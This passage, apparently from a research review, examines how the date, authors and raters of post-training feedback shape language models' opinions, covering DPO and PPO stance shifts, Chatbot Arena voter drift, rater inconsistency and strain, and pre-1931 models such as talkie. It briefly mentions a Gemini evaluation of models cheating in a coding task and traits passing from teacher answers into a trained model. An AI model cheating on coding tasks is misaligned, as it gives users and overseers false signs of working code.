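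|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

The same ratings, with the same date and the same "raters", moved the model's position on abortion by 0.90 under DPO and by almost nothing under PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' design, in which PPO's penalty keeps the model near its SFT version and SimPO stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by the required margin. They also argue that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already takes and moves only partway towards one it rarely takes. That fits the immigration results reasonably well, but on abortion the opposing stance rose even more than the supporting one.

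Following recommended settings, Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO twenty times higher than for PPO and SimPO, so larger steps may explain some of DPO's greater effect. Their follow-up tests varied the penalty strength and margin size but not the learning rate. PPO also had an effect in some cases. In the results for models that had SFT on Alpaca, PPO training towards opposition raised the opposing share on economic policy by 0.54. But the paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model there, so at least one of the two sets must be a mistake.

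In the rater experiments, Ali and colleagues began with models that had already been through post-training, and Sana and colleagues skipped SFT entirely. Usually SFT comes first, so the raters' preferences act on a model with established stances. In that case, the soft panel's small advantage might be even smaller, at least for opinions.

### Who writes the example answers

Google's models provide some evidence that SFT has a similar influence at a much larger scale. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 post from Google DeepMind, compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, with versions that had been pretrained and then given only SFT on Google's usual data. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the two kinds of model behaved much alike on ethical dilemmas, on refusing harmful and harmless requests,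 on cheating in a coding task, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini, and none of their tests asked for political opinions.

If SFT also sets opinions, the people or models that write the example answers could matter more than the raters. InstructGPT's contractors did both jobs, but today other models write most examples. Text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's example answers, had a liberal lean. A model trained on those answers may inherit part of that lean even if its developer hires no raters, and the demographics of any raters the developer did hire would not reveal its source. The relevant date is then the training cutoff of the model that wrote the examples, just as the rating model's cutoff is the relevant date when a model supplies the ratings.

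A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, tests whether a model picks up traits from the model whose answers it is trained to imitate. One such trait was "date confusion", in which Gemini's summaries of documents from 2026 sometimes included doubts that the year really was 2026. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with a different model's answers. Training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers produced date confusion, while training on Olmo's original answers, which came from two Chinese models, did not. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same, so the difference came from the answers.

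About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers only for those prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and using Olmo's answers only for those prompts was enough to prevent it. But when the researchers deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the confusion stayed almost as strong. They do not know exactly how the remaining answers produce it.

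Political opinions may not spread the way date confusion does. If they do, a model could still pick up the political leanings of the model that wrote its SFT data, even after the developer removes every political example. Having a different author rewrite the political examples would work better than deleting them.

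## Studies that follow human ratings over time

None of the training experiments varied the feedback date alone. Other researchers have tracked human ratings by asking people to judge the same material again as time passes. These studies don't show how a tuned model changes, but a period effect in a model has to begin as a change in the ratings it learns from.

### Votes on models that stayed the same

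The largest study of this kind uses Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) keeps only the votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor does not alter or models with published weights. This leaves 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

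They compared each pair only with itself in other months, so the arrival of better models on the site could not affect the result directly. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the estimated rise mostly describes that year. In a simpler check, the share also rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

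The site's totals alone do not show that voters became harsher. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because better answers roughly offset the harsher voting. A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023.

The voters were not necessarily the cause, since people may have started asking harder questions, vendors may have run the "same" model with different settings, and the website's design changed several times. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility:

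- With controls for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length, the rise was 1.57 points a month. For easy, single-question English prompts it was 1.30.
- Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, which suggests stable settings, it was 1.16.
- Within the periods between changes to the voting page, it was between 1.03 and 2.61, depending on how many of the changes they counted.

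The rise never disappeared, though some of these figures are well below 1.71. The public log contains no prompt text, so the controls for difficulty rely on tags that a language model assigned.

### Harsher voters or different voters

A rise in "both are bad" votes could reflect a change in who was voting, if the early voters were enthusiasts and the later ones sceptics. Chen and colleagues used three comparisons to separate this explanation from an effect of date.

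| Comparison | Votes | Rise per month, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same voter over time, for voters seen over at least a month | 365,074 | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 11,642 | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 344,524 | 1.25 |

If the pool had changed but individuals had not, the first two rows would be near zero. The second row is the stricter test because it also rules out voters being shown pairs they disliked more in later months. But it is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.68, so it does not show that the true rise was larger than 1.90. The last row shows that later arrivals were already harsher when they joined, so using the site had not made them harsher, although they may also have been a different sort of person.

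The "same voter" label is only approximate because the log identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address. A household or university may share one address, and one person may vote from several. If the people behind a shared address changed, the first two rows would include some population effect. The voters in the first row were also unusually active, making up 6% of the addresses but casting 29% of the votes.

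The month a rater arrived plus the time since arrival gives the calendar month, just as birth year plus age gives the current year, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. On this evidence, a developer could still expect outright rejections to rise by about 1.25 points a month if it recruited new raters each time, and by about 1.90 points a month if it returned to the same raters.

The drift was also shared across models. Chen and colleagues found a significant rise for seventeen of eighteen frozen models with many votes, averaging 1.40 points a month over all eighteen. For each model, they then estimated how much harsher each month was using only pairs without that model. Subtracting that amount reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. If vendors had been quietly degrading particular models, the votes on other models would not have predicted the decline so well. The same logic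 underlies frozen reference items, which are prompts with fixed answers that raters judge again at each date.

Chen and colleagues think voters grew used to better AI and judged old models against a higher standard. This is plausible, but the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so if exposure matters, its effect is gradual.

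### Scores carry a date, and choices may carry less of one

When people chose a winner, they were also judging the two answers relative to each other. Among those votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time, and its share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). Over the same seven and a half months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

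Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a model of a voter who has a minimum standard. Suppose one answer has quality 5 and the other 6. A voter whose standard is 4 picks the second answer. If that standard rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the second answer is still better. Drifting standards can therefore change absolute verdicts without changing which of two answers on the same screen a voter prefers.

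The flat trend covers only 2024. In the first months after May 2023, the stronger model's share dropped, at its lowest to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Few people voted then, and on few models, so the drop may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume that relative choices stay the same over time. The calculation also leaves out everyone who voted "both are bad", and nobody knows which answer they would have picked if forced to choose.

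The distinction between rankings and scores matters because developers collect both. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, while PRISM's raters gave scores and Ali and colleagues used a five-point scale. If a developer used every answer that raters called acceptable as an SFT example, the older part of the dataset would contain weaker answers, because an answer of a given quality would have passed more easily in 2023 than in 2024. Turning scores into pairs would be worse. When two answers are equally good, the one scored a year earlier will tend to have the higher score, so the developer would train the model to prefer whatever was typical of older answers. Comparing only answers that raters scored at about the same time avoids this.

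The Arena data do not rule out a period effect on opinions in the pairwise preferences that most preference optimization uses. If raters' standards rise, both answers' scores fall together. Subtracting 1 from both scores in the reward model's formula does not change the gap between them, so the odds stay the same. A shift in public opinion does change the gap, because it favours one side. If one answer supports a policy and the other opposes it, and growing support raises the first answer's score by 0.4, an even choice becomes 60 to 40, and pairwise feedback would reflect that change.

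Chen and colleagues could not look for such a shift, because the log has no prompts or answers and no information about voters' age, education or politics. They presumably measured mostly answer quality. Their study shows that the date of a rating can matter when the people and the models stay the same, but it does not estimate how much ratings of answers about abortion or immigration would change over five years.

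### How often people disagree with themselves

A comparison across years also has to allow for people's answers changing for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured such changes in judgments about who should get a donated kidney. Participants chose between two hypothetical patients described by eight features, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of features and the positions of the patients shuffled so people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, all within about two weeks.

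On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were split. Keswani and colleagues also found more inconsistency among people who weighed many features at once.

Two rounds of answers would differ more often than the figure suggests. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten and patient B twice departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers differ, or 36%. A researcher who asked this person once in 2024 and once in 2026 would have about a one-in-three chance of recording a change of opinion where there was none.

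Averages over many raters are much less noisy than one person's ratings, because people who switch one way largely offset those who switch the other. Suppose 400 raters judge the same pair of answers at two dates, and 30% of them switch purely by chance. The standard error of the change in the pool's preference is then about 2.7 points. American acceptance of same-sex relations, which was among the fastest-moving opinions, rose by about 1.8 points a year between 2002 and 2018. With one item and 400 raters, chance could therefore hide a year of even this change, though using more items would reduce the problem. A shift over several years also has to be larger than this noise to be detected.

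Some of the movement followed a pattern, with about half of the 404 participants relying more and more on the features they cared about most as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some may have been getting tired and others working out what they really thought. Either way, practice changed people's judgments within two weeks, and a developer who brought the same raters back might mistake this for the effect of the date. Keswani and colleagues measured change over days, and they note that larger changes might appear over longer periods.

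Ratings of chatbot answers show a similar pattern, with large differences between tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged stored pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was poor where they had called one answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models on the "much better" judgments alone. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, annotators rated repeated pairs of responses after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. They were judging qualities such as similarity in form and meaning, which depends less on taste.

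People sometimes change a rating because they have learned something, even if their values have stayed the same. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated a model's answers straight away and again later. They often revised their ratings after acting on the advice, especially for accuracy and relevance.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not record a preference. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. The two scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in 136 of these pairs (about 20%). One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

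They then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the material was exactly the same. In 25, they judged that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought people had formed a view on the spot, and a different one each time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they show what kinds of inconsistency occur but not how common each kind is.

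Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning from. But they offer evidence that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, so the errors don't average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

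The effect of removing inconsistent raters could easily be mistaken for a period effect. If a developer collected harm ratings from everybody in 2024 but removed inconsistent raters as a quality check in 2026, the 2026 ratings would be stricter even if nobody's views had changed. Matching the two pools on demographics would not help much, because demographic and ideological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

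Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize missing preferences, while most people in the panel surveys had settled views with random variation around them. Both can be right, because many people have thought about abortion but few have thought about how a chatbot should greet them. Guidelines probably influence raters' choices more when raters have no view of their own, which would make a guideline effect larger on obscure questions than on familiar ones.

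### Tired or distressed raters

Working conditions could shift ratings too. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes people labelling the sentiment of tweets at their own pace. Their agreement was 0.98 (0 is chance) on tweets they all labelled within the same minute and about 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when academic pressure had slowed the annotators down. Time, workload and the batch of tweets changed together, so the study cannot show that time alone caused the drop.

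Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that developers check for this kind of problem. They are concerned with sustained strain, for example among raters who spend months reading about abuse and self-harm. Their hypothesis is that such raters come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the supportive answer by δ, then

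observed preference = normal preference + f × δ

If a 15-point shift affects 20% of ratings, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this 3-point error, because it is always in the same direction. Preference optimization could then enlarge the effect, depending on how strongly it pushes the model towards high-scoring answers.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together, which makes the bias harder to detect. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their ratings then give about as much information as ratings from 48 independent raters.

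All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect in any deployed model, and the evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for supportive answers grows with exposure, requires records that only developers and vendors hold. They plan a pilot on three training stages of one open model, which could show whether emotional style changes between stages but not whether strained raters caused the change.

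If the hypothesis is right, the same raters under the same guidelines would give different ratings in month six than in month one, and an analyst would attribute the difference to the date. But the predicted change is in emotional tone, so it would not by itself explain why tuned models give more liberal answers to survey questions.

### The same items, years apart

None of these studies had comparable groups of people judge the same chatbot answers about politics years apart. Even PRISM's returning raters held new conversations with different models. The nearest substitutes come from research on manners, emotions and fact-checking.

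In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked Americans how appropriate 37 everyday behaviours were in various situations. They took 14 of these, including shouting, eating and laughing, from a study done about fifty years earlier. The new raters were less tolerant than the earlier ones of behaviour that is loud, aggressive or takes up a lot of space. However, the earlier raters were all college students, so both the date and the rater pool changed. The earlier study found that ratings differed much more between behaviours and situations than between raters. This is slight evidence that the change in rater pool mattered little, since that study compared only students with one another.

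In a much larger comparison, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared the results with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. If ratings of chatbot answers change in the same way, newer feedback could make a model more permissive on some subjects and less so on others, and a single average across subjects would hide much of the period effect.

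Psychologists have also worried that people now react less strongly to a standard set of emotional pictures, most from the late 1980s. Some studies found weaker reactions than the original ratings recorded, but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. *The Affective Slider* describes a later experiment that collected new ratings of the pictures to test whether heavy exposure to media had dulled people's reactions. This resembles the Arena result, where people's reactions changed while the material stayed the same.

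Ratings were more stable in the closest case involving machine-written text. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-check, one a reference text and two written by models, by how well they covered the important points. New raters ranked the explanations for 40 items, and the results followed a similar pattern to the originals. These were relative judgments, like the Arena choices that held steady in 2024, and people have little reason to change their opinions about how well a text covers the facts.

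## Models trained on old text and tuned with modern help

Modern opinions can also enter a model without human raters. A few groups have trained base models only on text from before 1914 or before 1931, then tuned them with help from today's language models. Any modern opinion in these models must therefore come from post-training or from a later document included in the corpus by mistake.

### talkie, with Claude as its judge

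In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe what they believe is the largest of these models. talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They built their own three-stage post-training because ready-made tuning data would have brought in modern knowledge, style and expectations of what a chatbot should be like.

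1. SFT on questions and answers drawn from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias.
2. Preference optimization with DPO. talkie answered prompts, such as requests for a summary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, judged how well the answers followed the instructions. The judge's average rating on test prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
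3. More SFT, on selected conversations between talkie and another Claude model, Opus 4.6.

In the second stage, the judge only chooses among answers that talkie wrote. It can't add a fact that talkie never mentions, but it can make an occasional habit or opinion much more common. Suppose talkie approves of married women taking paid work in 30% of its answers. If it writes two answers, both will approve 9% of the time and exactly one will approve 42% of the time. If the judge always picked the approving answer when the two disagreed, 51% of the preferred answers would approve. If talkie learned to match that share and then wrote new pairs, the next round would reach 76%. But Claude was judging how well talkie followed instructions, so any real effect on its opinions was probably much weaker.

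Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their one example is a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie that began writing in listicles, the numbered lists common on the web, after reinforcement learning. Old cookbooks contain lists too, but Levine and colleagues trace the habit to the training stage that a modern model judged. This is good evidence that post-training can import a present-day habit without a human rater, though a formatting habit is very different from an opinion about abortion. They hope to use base models trained on old text as judges in future.

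In *Introducing talkie* (2026), the blogger Simon Willison notes that the chat model "isn't entirely pure" because modern models helped to tune it. The model was still old-fashioned enough to fail his usual test, which is to generate an SVG (an image written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that such an image "was generated in 1860".

### Leaks in the old text

Modern text also got into the corpus, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the text with a classifier that looked for anachronisms, but the smaller version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern opinion in the tuned model could therefore have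 come from the base model. Testing both models would help check this.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested models' historical knowledge by asking about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond what the question supplied. The table also includes their own model, TypewriterLM, in its base version and two tuned versions.

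| Model | Events before the cutoff, % recalled | Events after the cutoff, % recalled |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| talkie, tuned | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 20.3 | 0.6 |

After tuning, talkie recalled about nine of the 1,025 later events, up from three. Its recall of events before 1931 rose sixfold. Tuning taught the model to answer questions, which would also expose later facts that the base model already held. The test therefore gives no sign that post-training with Claude's help added much modern knowledge.

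### A vocabulary rule for the 1913 model

TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues wanted to keep modern influence out of the tuning as well as the pretraining. They argue that removing modern facts from the tuning data is not enough, because modern language carries modern meanings and habits of thought. To take an invented example, an answer about "gender roles" in marriage might mention no event after 1913, but a writer of that time would not have framed the subject that way.

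They require every word of an answer to come from the pre-1913 passage it is based on, except for a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou", and small corrections for scanning errors and word endings. Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program checks each answer and rejects any that break these rules.

A modern model then ranked the surviving answers by quality, and the best 1,000 became the core of a small training set. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each answer, and people reviewed the results for coherence and leaks. For the larger set of 287,860 examples, the researchers trained their own 1913 model to write the questions, so modern models supplied neither the questions nor the vocabulary of the answers, though a modern model still filtered the pairs.

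The rule restricts words more tightly than opinions. A writer can often rearrange a passage's words to express a different view, and a modern judge choosing among answers may prefer those that suit modern taste. The larger set reduces the second problem but does not remove it.

The loss in ability was modest. On 376 general requests, the two tuned versions won 46.5% and 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a similar model tuned on answers that a modern model wrote freely. But GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size, so the rule may have reduced ability more than those figures suggest.

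TypewriterLM's base text also contained material from after 1913. The model generated text about Czechoslovakia becoming a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to long-running series of publications that the library had dated by their first year. They add that values from after 1913 may have leaked too, which their tests would not detect because someone would have to draw out particular answers and judge them.

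### Tuning that made the prose older

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, which the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers for controlled comparisons. According to the twin's own page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, its training text was 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The two base models have the same architecture and amount of training, so a difference between them should come from the text. The makers released no tuned version of the twin, so half of a crossed experiment remains for others to do.

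In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested all three models on questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. For each question, they checked whether a model gave the real answer from the period a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic answers.

| Real answer ranked first, % | talkie, base | talkie, tuned | Modern twin, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a text | 39.5 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
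| Writing a passage for a given setting | 24.9 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

In the first two rows, the choice of pretraining text changed the score by 11 to 21 points, and tuning with Claude's help changed it by one or two. In the third row, however, tuning lowered the score by 19 points, more than the gap between the two base models. Tuning may have changed the kind of answer talkie predicts for a factual question.

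Underwood and colleagues also had the models write freely and used a trained classifier to date the prose. The base version of talkie sounded about 30 years more modern than the question required, and the tuned version about 13 years. Tuning in 2026 with a 2026 judge therefore made the prose sound older. On a separate scale of how well a text passes for human writing, talkie scored 32.6 before tuning and 32.1 after, so Claude had little effect on that measure either.

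One reason may be the reference works. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, suggests in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that etiquette manuals pulled the chat version back towards "the late Victorian parlor", although the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. One of the manuals dates from 1859. When Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. But he gives no such figure for the base model, and talkie's corpus contains much nineteenth-century text, which could also explain the early date. The tuned version may also be better at writing for the date it is given.

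If Breen is right, an example answer from 1859 passes on the habits of 1859 even if a developer selected it last week.

### Asking a modern model to write as if in the past

Telling a modern model to write as someone from 1913 would be cheaper. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A classifier then estimated the date of each continuation. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it twenty examples instead of one did not help. The estimates for a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 came very close to the real distribution of dates.

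GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about two thousand period passages also fooled the classifier, but people were harder to fool. In a second test, expert readers saw four answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real book, and tried to pick the real one.

| Source of the answer | Chosen as the real one, % |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the period | 30 |
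| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 4 |

This supports Luo and colleagues' view that asking a modern model to imitate old language leaves traces of the present in its output. For style, though, the prompting result is out of date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found that GPT-4o's prose sounded 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's was off by only four.

The newer models imitate the style of the past more convincingly than its content. Their passages scored at most 71.7 on a scale where real passages average 90, and they tend to exaggerate old social norms, for instance by making women in fiction too pious. Saha and colleagues asked for attitudes in particular survey years and found the opposite error, with predictions that changed too little between dates. Because of these errors, a modern model playing a person from 1913 can't replace one trained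 on text from that time.

### Old opinion polls

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closest to measuring opinions. They mainly wanted to see whether talking to talkie changes how people today think about the past, but for this they needed to know talkie's moral views. They took eight questions from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and same-sex relations, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. For example, a 1936 question about married women earning money became a sentence that describes such a woman and stops just before judging her. GPT-5.5 and talkie each completed every sentence 25 times, giving a one-word judgment and then a reason.

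The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects. talkie called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful". The method partly explains the gap, because the researchers chose contested subjects and shortlisted the General Social Survey questions by how far public opinion had moved. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had declined to do so in 94 of 300 early trials.

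The match with the polls was weak. talkie's usual verdict agreed with the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on five of the eight questions, and coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so opinion could have changed between the end of talkie's training text and the poll.

A further problem is who wrote the text. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that such models reproduce surviving archives, with their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, rather than the beliefs of past populations. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and had jobs such as physician or journalist. A gap between talkie and a 1936 poll could therefore come from the date or from who was writing, which is the same problem that ratings have.

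Yakura and colleagues also contradict themselves about which version of talkie they used. They refer to the instruction-tuned version in one appendix, but state in another that the model had no instruction tuning. If they used the tuned version, some very old-fashioned opinions remained after tuning with Claude as the judge. If they used the base version, the experiment gives no information about post-training. They tested only one version, so the results can't show how tuning changed talkie's opinions in either case.

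### Opinions before and after tuning

None of these studies asked a historical base model and its tuned version the same opinion questions. Luo and colleagues compared the two on knowledge, and *Chronologic* compared them on knowledge and style. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth both pretrained and tuned their models on text from before a cutoff date. They write in *History LLMs* that these models reproduce the "normative judgments" of a period more reliably, but they give no figures.

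Evidence from experiments on other models is mixed on what such a comparison would find. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that value preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs, which would make a model tuned with Claude's help more modern. It also reports that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion already in the corpus, which would make a model trained mostly on the writing of well-off Victorian men more Victorian. Tuning could therefore make talkie more modern on some subjects and more Victorian on others.

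## Study designs that would separate date from raters

Researchers could partly isolate the effect of the feedback date by using archives of old ratings, panels of returning raters or polls from different years. Each approach requires an assumption that could be false.

### Rating old answers again

Suppose a developer kept its 2022 prompts, answers and rater choices, and now has two new pools of raters judge the same pairs of answers. The matched pool has the same mix of ages, nationalities and schooling as the 2022 raters, and the representative pool mirrors the public. Half of each pool works under the 2022 guidelines and half under the current ones. The table gives invented results for the percentage of choices that went to the more liberal answer.

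| | Original or matched pool | Representative pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, old guidelines | 65 | no data |
| Now, old guidelines | 71 | 58 |
| Now, new guidelines | 74 | 64 |

The period effect is the 6-point rise from 65% to 71%, since the kind of rater and the guidelines stayed the same. The population effect today is 13 points (71 − 58). The guideline effect is 3 points in the matched pool and 6 in the representative one.

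Two dates, two rater pools and two sets of guidelines make eight combinations. Archived ratings cover one, and new raters can cover four. The other three would require 2022 ratings that nobody collected, so a researcher can only infer what a representative pool would have chosen that year. If the six-point rise applied to everyone, the representative pool's 2022 figure would have been 52%, and the gap between the pools would have been 13 points then too. If the public's opinions shifted more or less than the raters' did, the gap was different when the developer tuned the model.

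A 2022 poll that asked the public a similar question is the best substitute for the missing figure. Asking today's raters how they would have judged in 2022 relies on their memory. Using a language model to simulate the public of 2022 is no better, because Saha and colleagues found that models underestimate how much opinion changed between years.

The design also assumes that matched raters differ from the original ones only in the date of rating, which is hard to guarantee. The original raters may have passed a screening test that the new ones did not take. PRISM is the best public archive for such a study because it records who gave each rating and when, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so new raters would be judging answers to other people's questions. The models were also told to keep their answers under 50 words, and people who now use chatbots every day may find such short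 answers lacking in detail.

Frozen reference items can detect some of these problems. The set should include non-political pairs, such as a clear recipe and a muddled one. If the share of raters choosing the liberal answer rises by six points while the share choosing the clear recipe stays level, a general change in how carefully people rate probably doesn't explain the rise. Reference items are even more useful for scores, whose meaning can drift in either direction. Chen and colleagues found that ratings on Chatbot Arena grew harsher, but they also cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

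Subtracting the change in the neutral items from the change in the political ones is valid only if the drift affected both kinds of item equally. Items can also become outdated. An answer that named the president correctly in 2022 may be wrong today, and raters will mark it down for that. Researchers should remove such items before they see any results. They should also replace part of the set each round, because raters who recognise an item may repeat their earlier rating.

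### Reweighting dated ratings

Reweighting needs no new ratings. The researcher takes a set of ratings with a known date and gives more weight to people from groups that the pool under-represents:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

In the earlier invented example, under-35s made up 30% of the public and 75% of the 2022 rater pool, so each young rater gets a weight of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 and each older rater gets 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. These weights produce that example's fall in approval from 65% to 56%.

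Large weights reduce precision because a few people then determine much of the result. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted ratings is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 ratings from this pool, that is 1,000²/2,080, or about 481. Reweighting also can't represent groups that are missing altogether. Nobody aged 65 or over answered OpenAI's survey of its contractors, so calculating a weight for that group would mean dividing by zero.

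Researchers who match raters on several traits usually match each trait separately, because they have too few raters for every combination. Sana and colleagues did this when they matched PRISM raters to seven US targets. A pool matched this way can have the right shares of older people and graduates even if nearly all its older members are graduates. The targets should also come from about the same year as the ratings. Otherwise the weights add changes in the population's make-up to the result.

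Weighting raters by demographic group works only if, within each group, raters judge as other members of the group would. Unmeasured traits can make this false without any sign in the data. Suppose that at every age 75% of raters and 50% of the public are liberals, the rest are conservatives, and 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approve of a policy. Then 70% of raters approve, compared with 60% of the public. Weighting by age leaves the 70% unchanged, and a researcher might attribute the extra ten points to the date.

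Even pollsters, who sample people at random, adjust for politics. The US polling company Gallup (2024) weighted its June telephone poll by gender, age, race, education, region and a few other traits. Gallup (2026) added party identification to the list. Developers could also record their raters' politics and have them answer a few poll questions with known national results. If the weighted answers differ widely from those results, the weights lack a trait that matters.

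### Following the same raters for years

In a panel, the same people judge the same items again later. Their schooling, nationality and much of their personality stay the same, including traits that nobody recorded. The panel therefore measures change within people, which combines ageing with the effect of events (α + π in the earlier notation).

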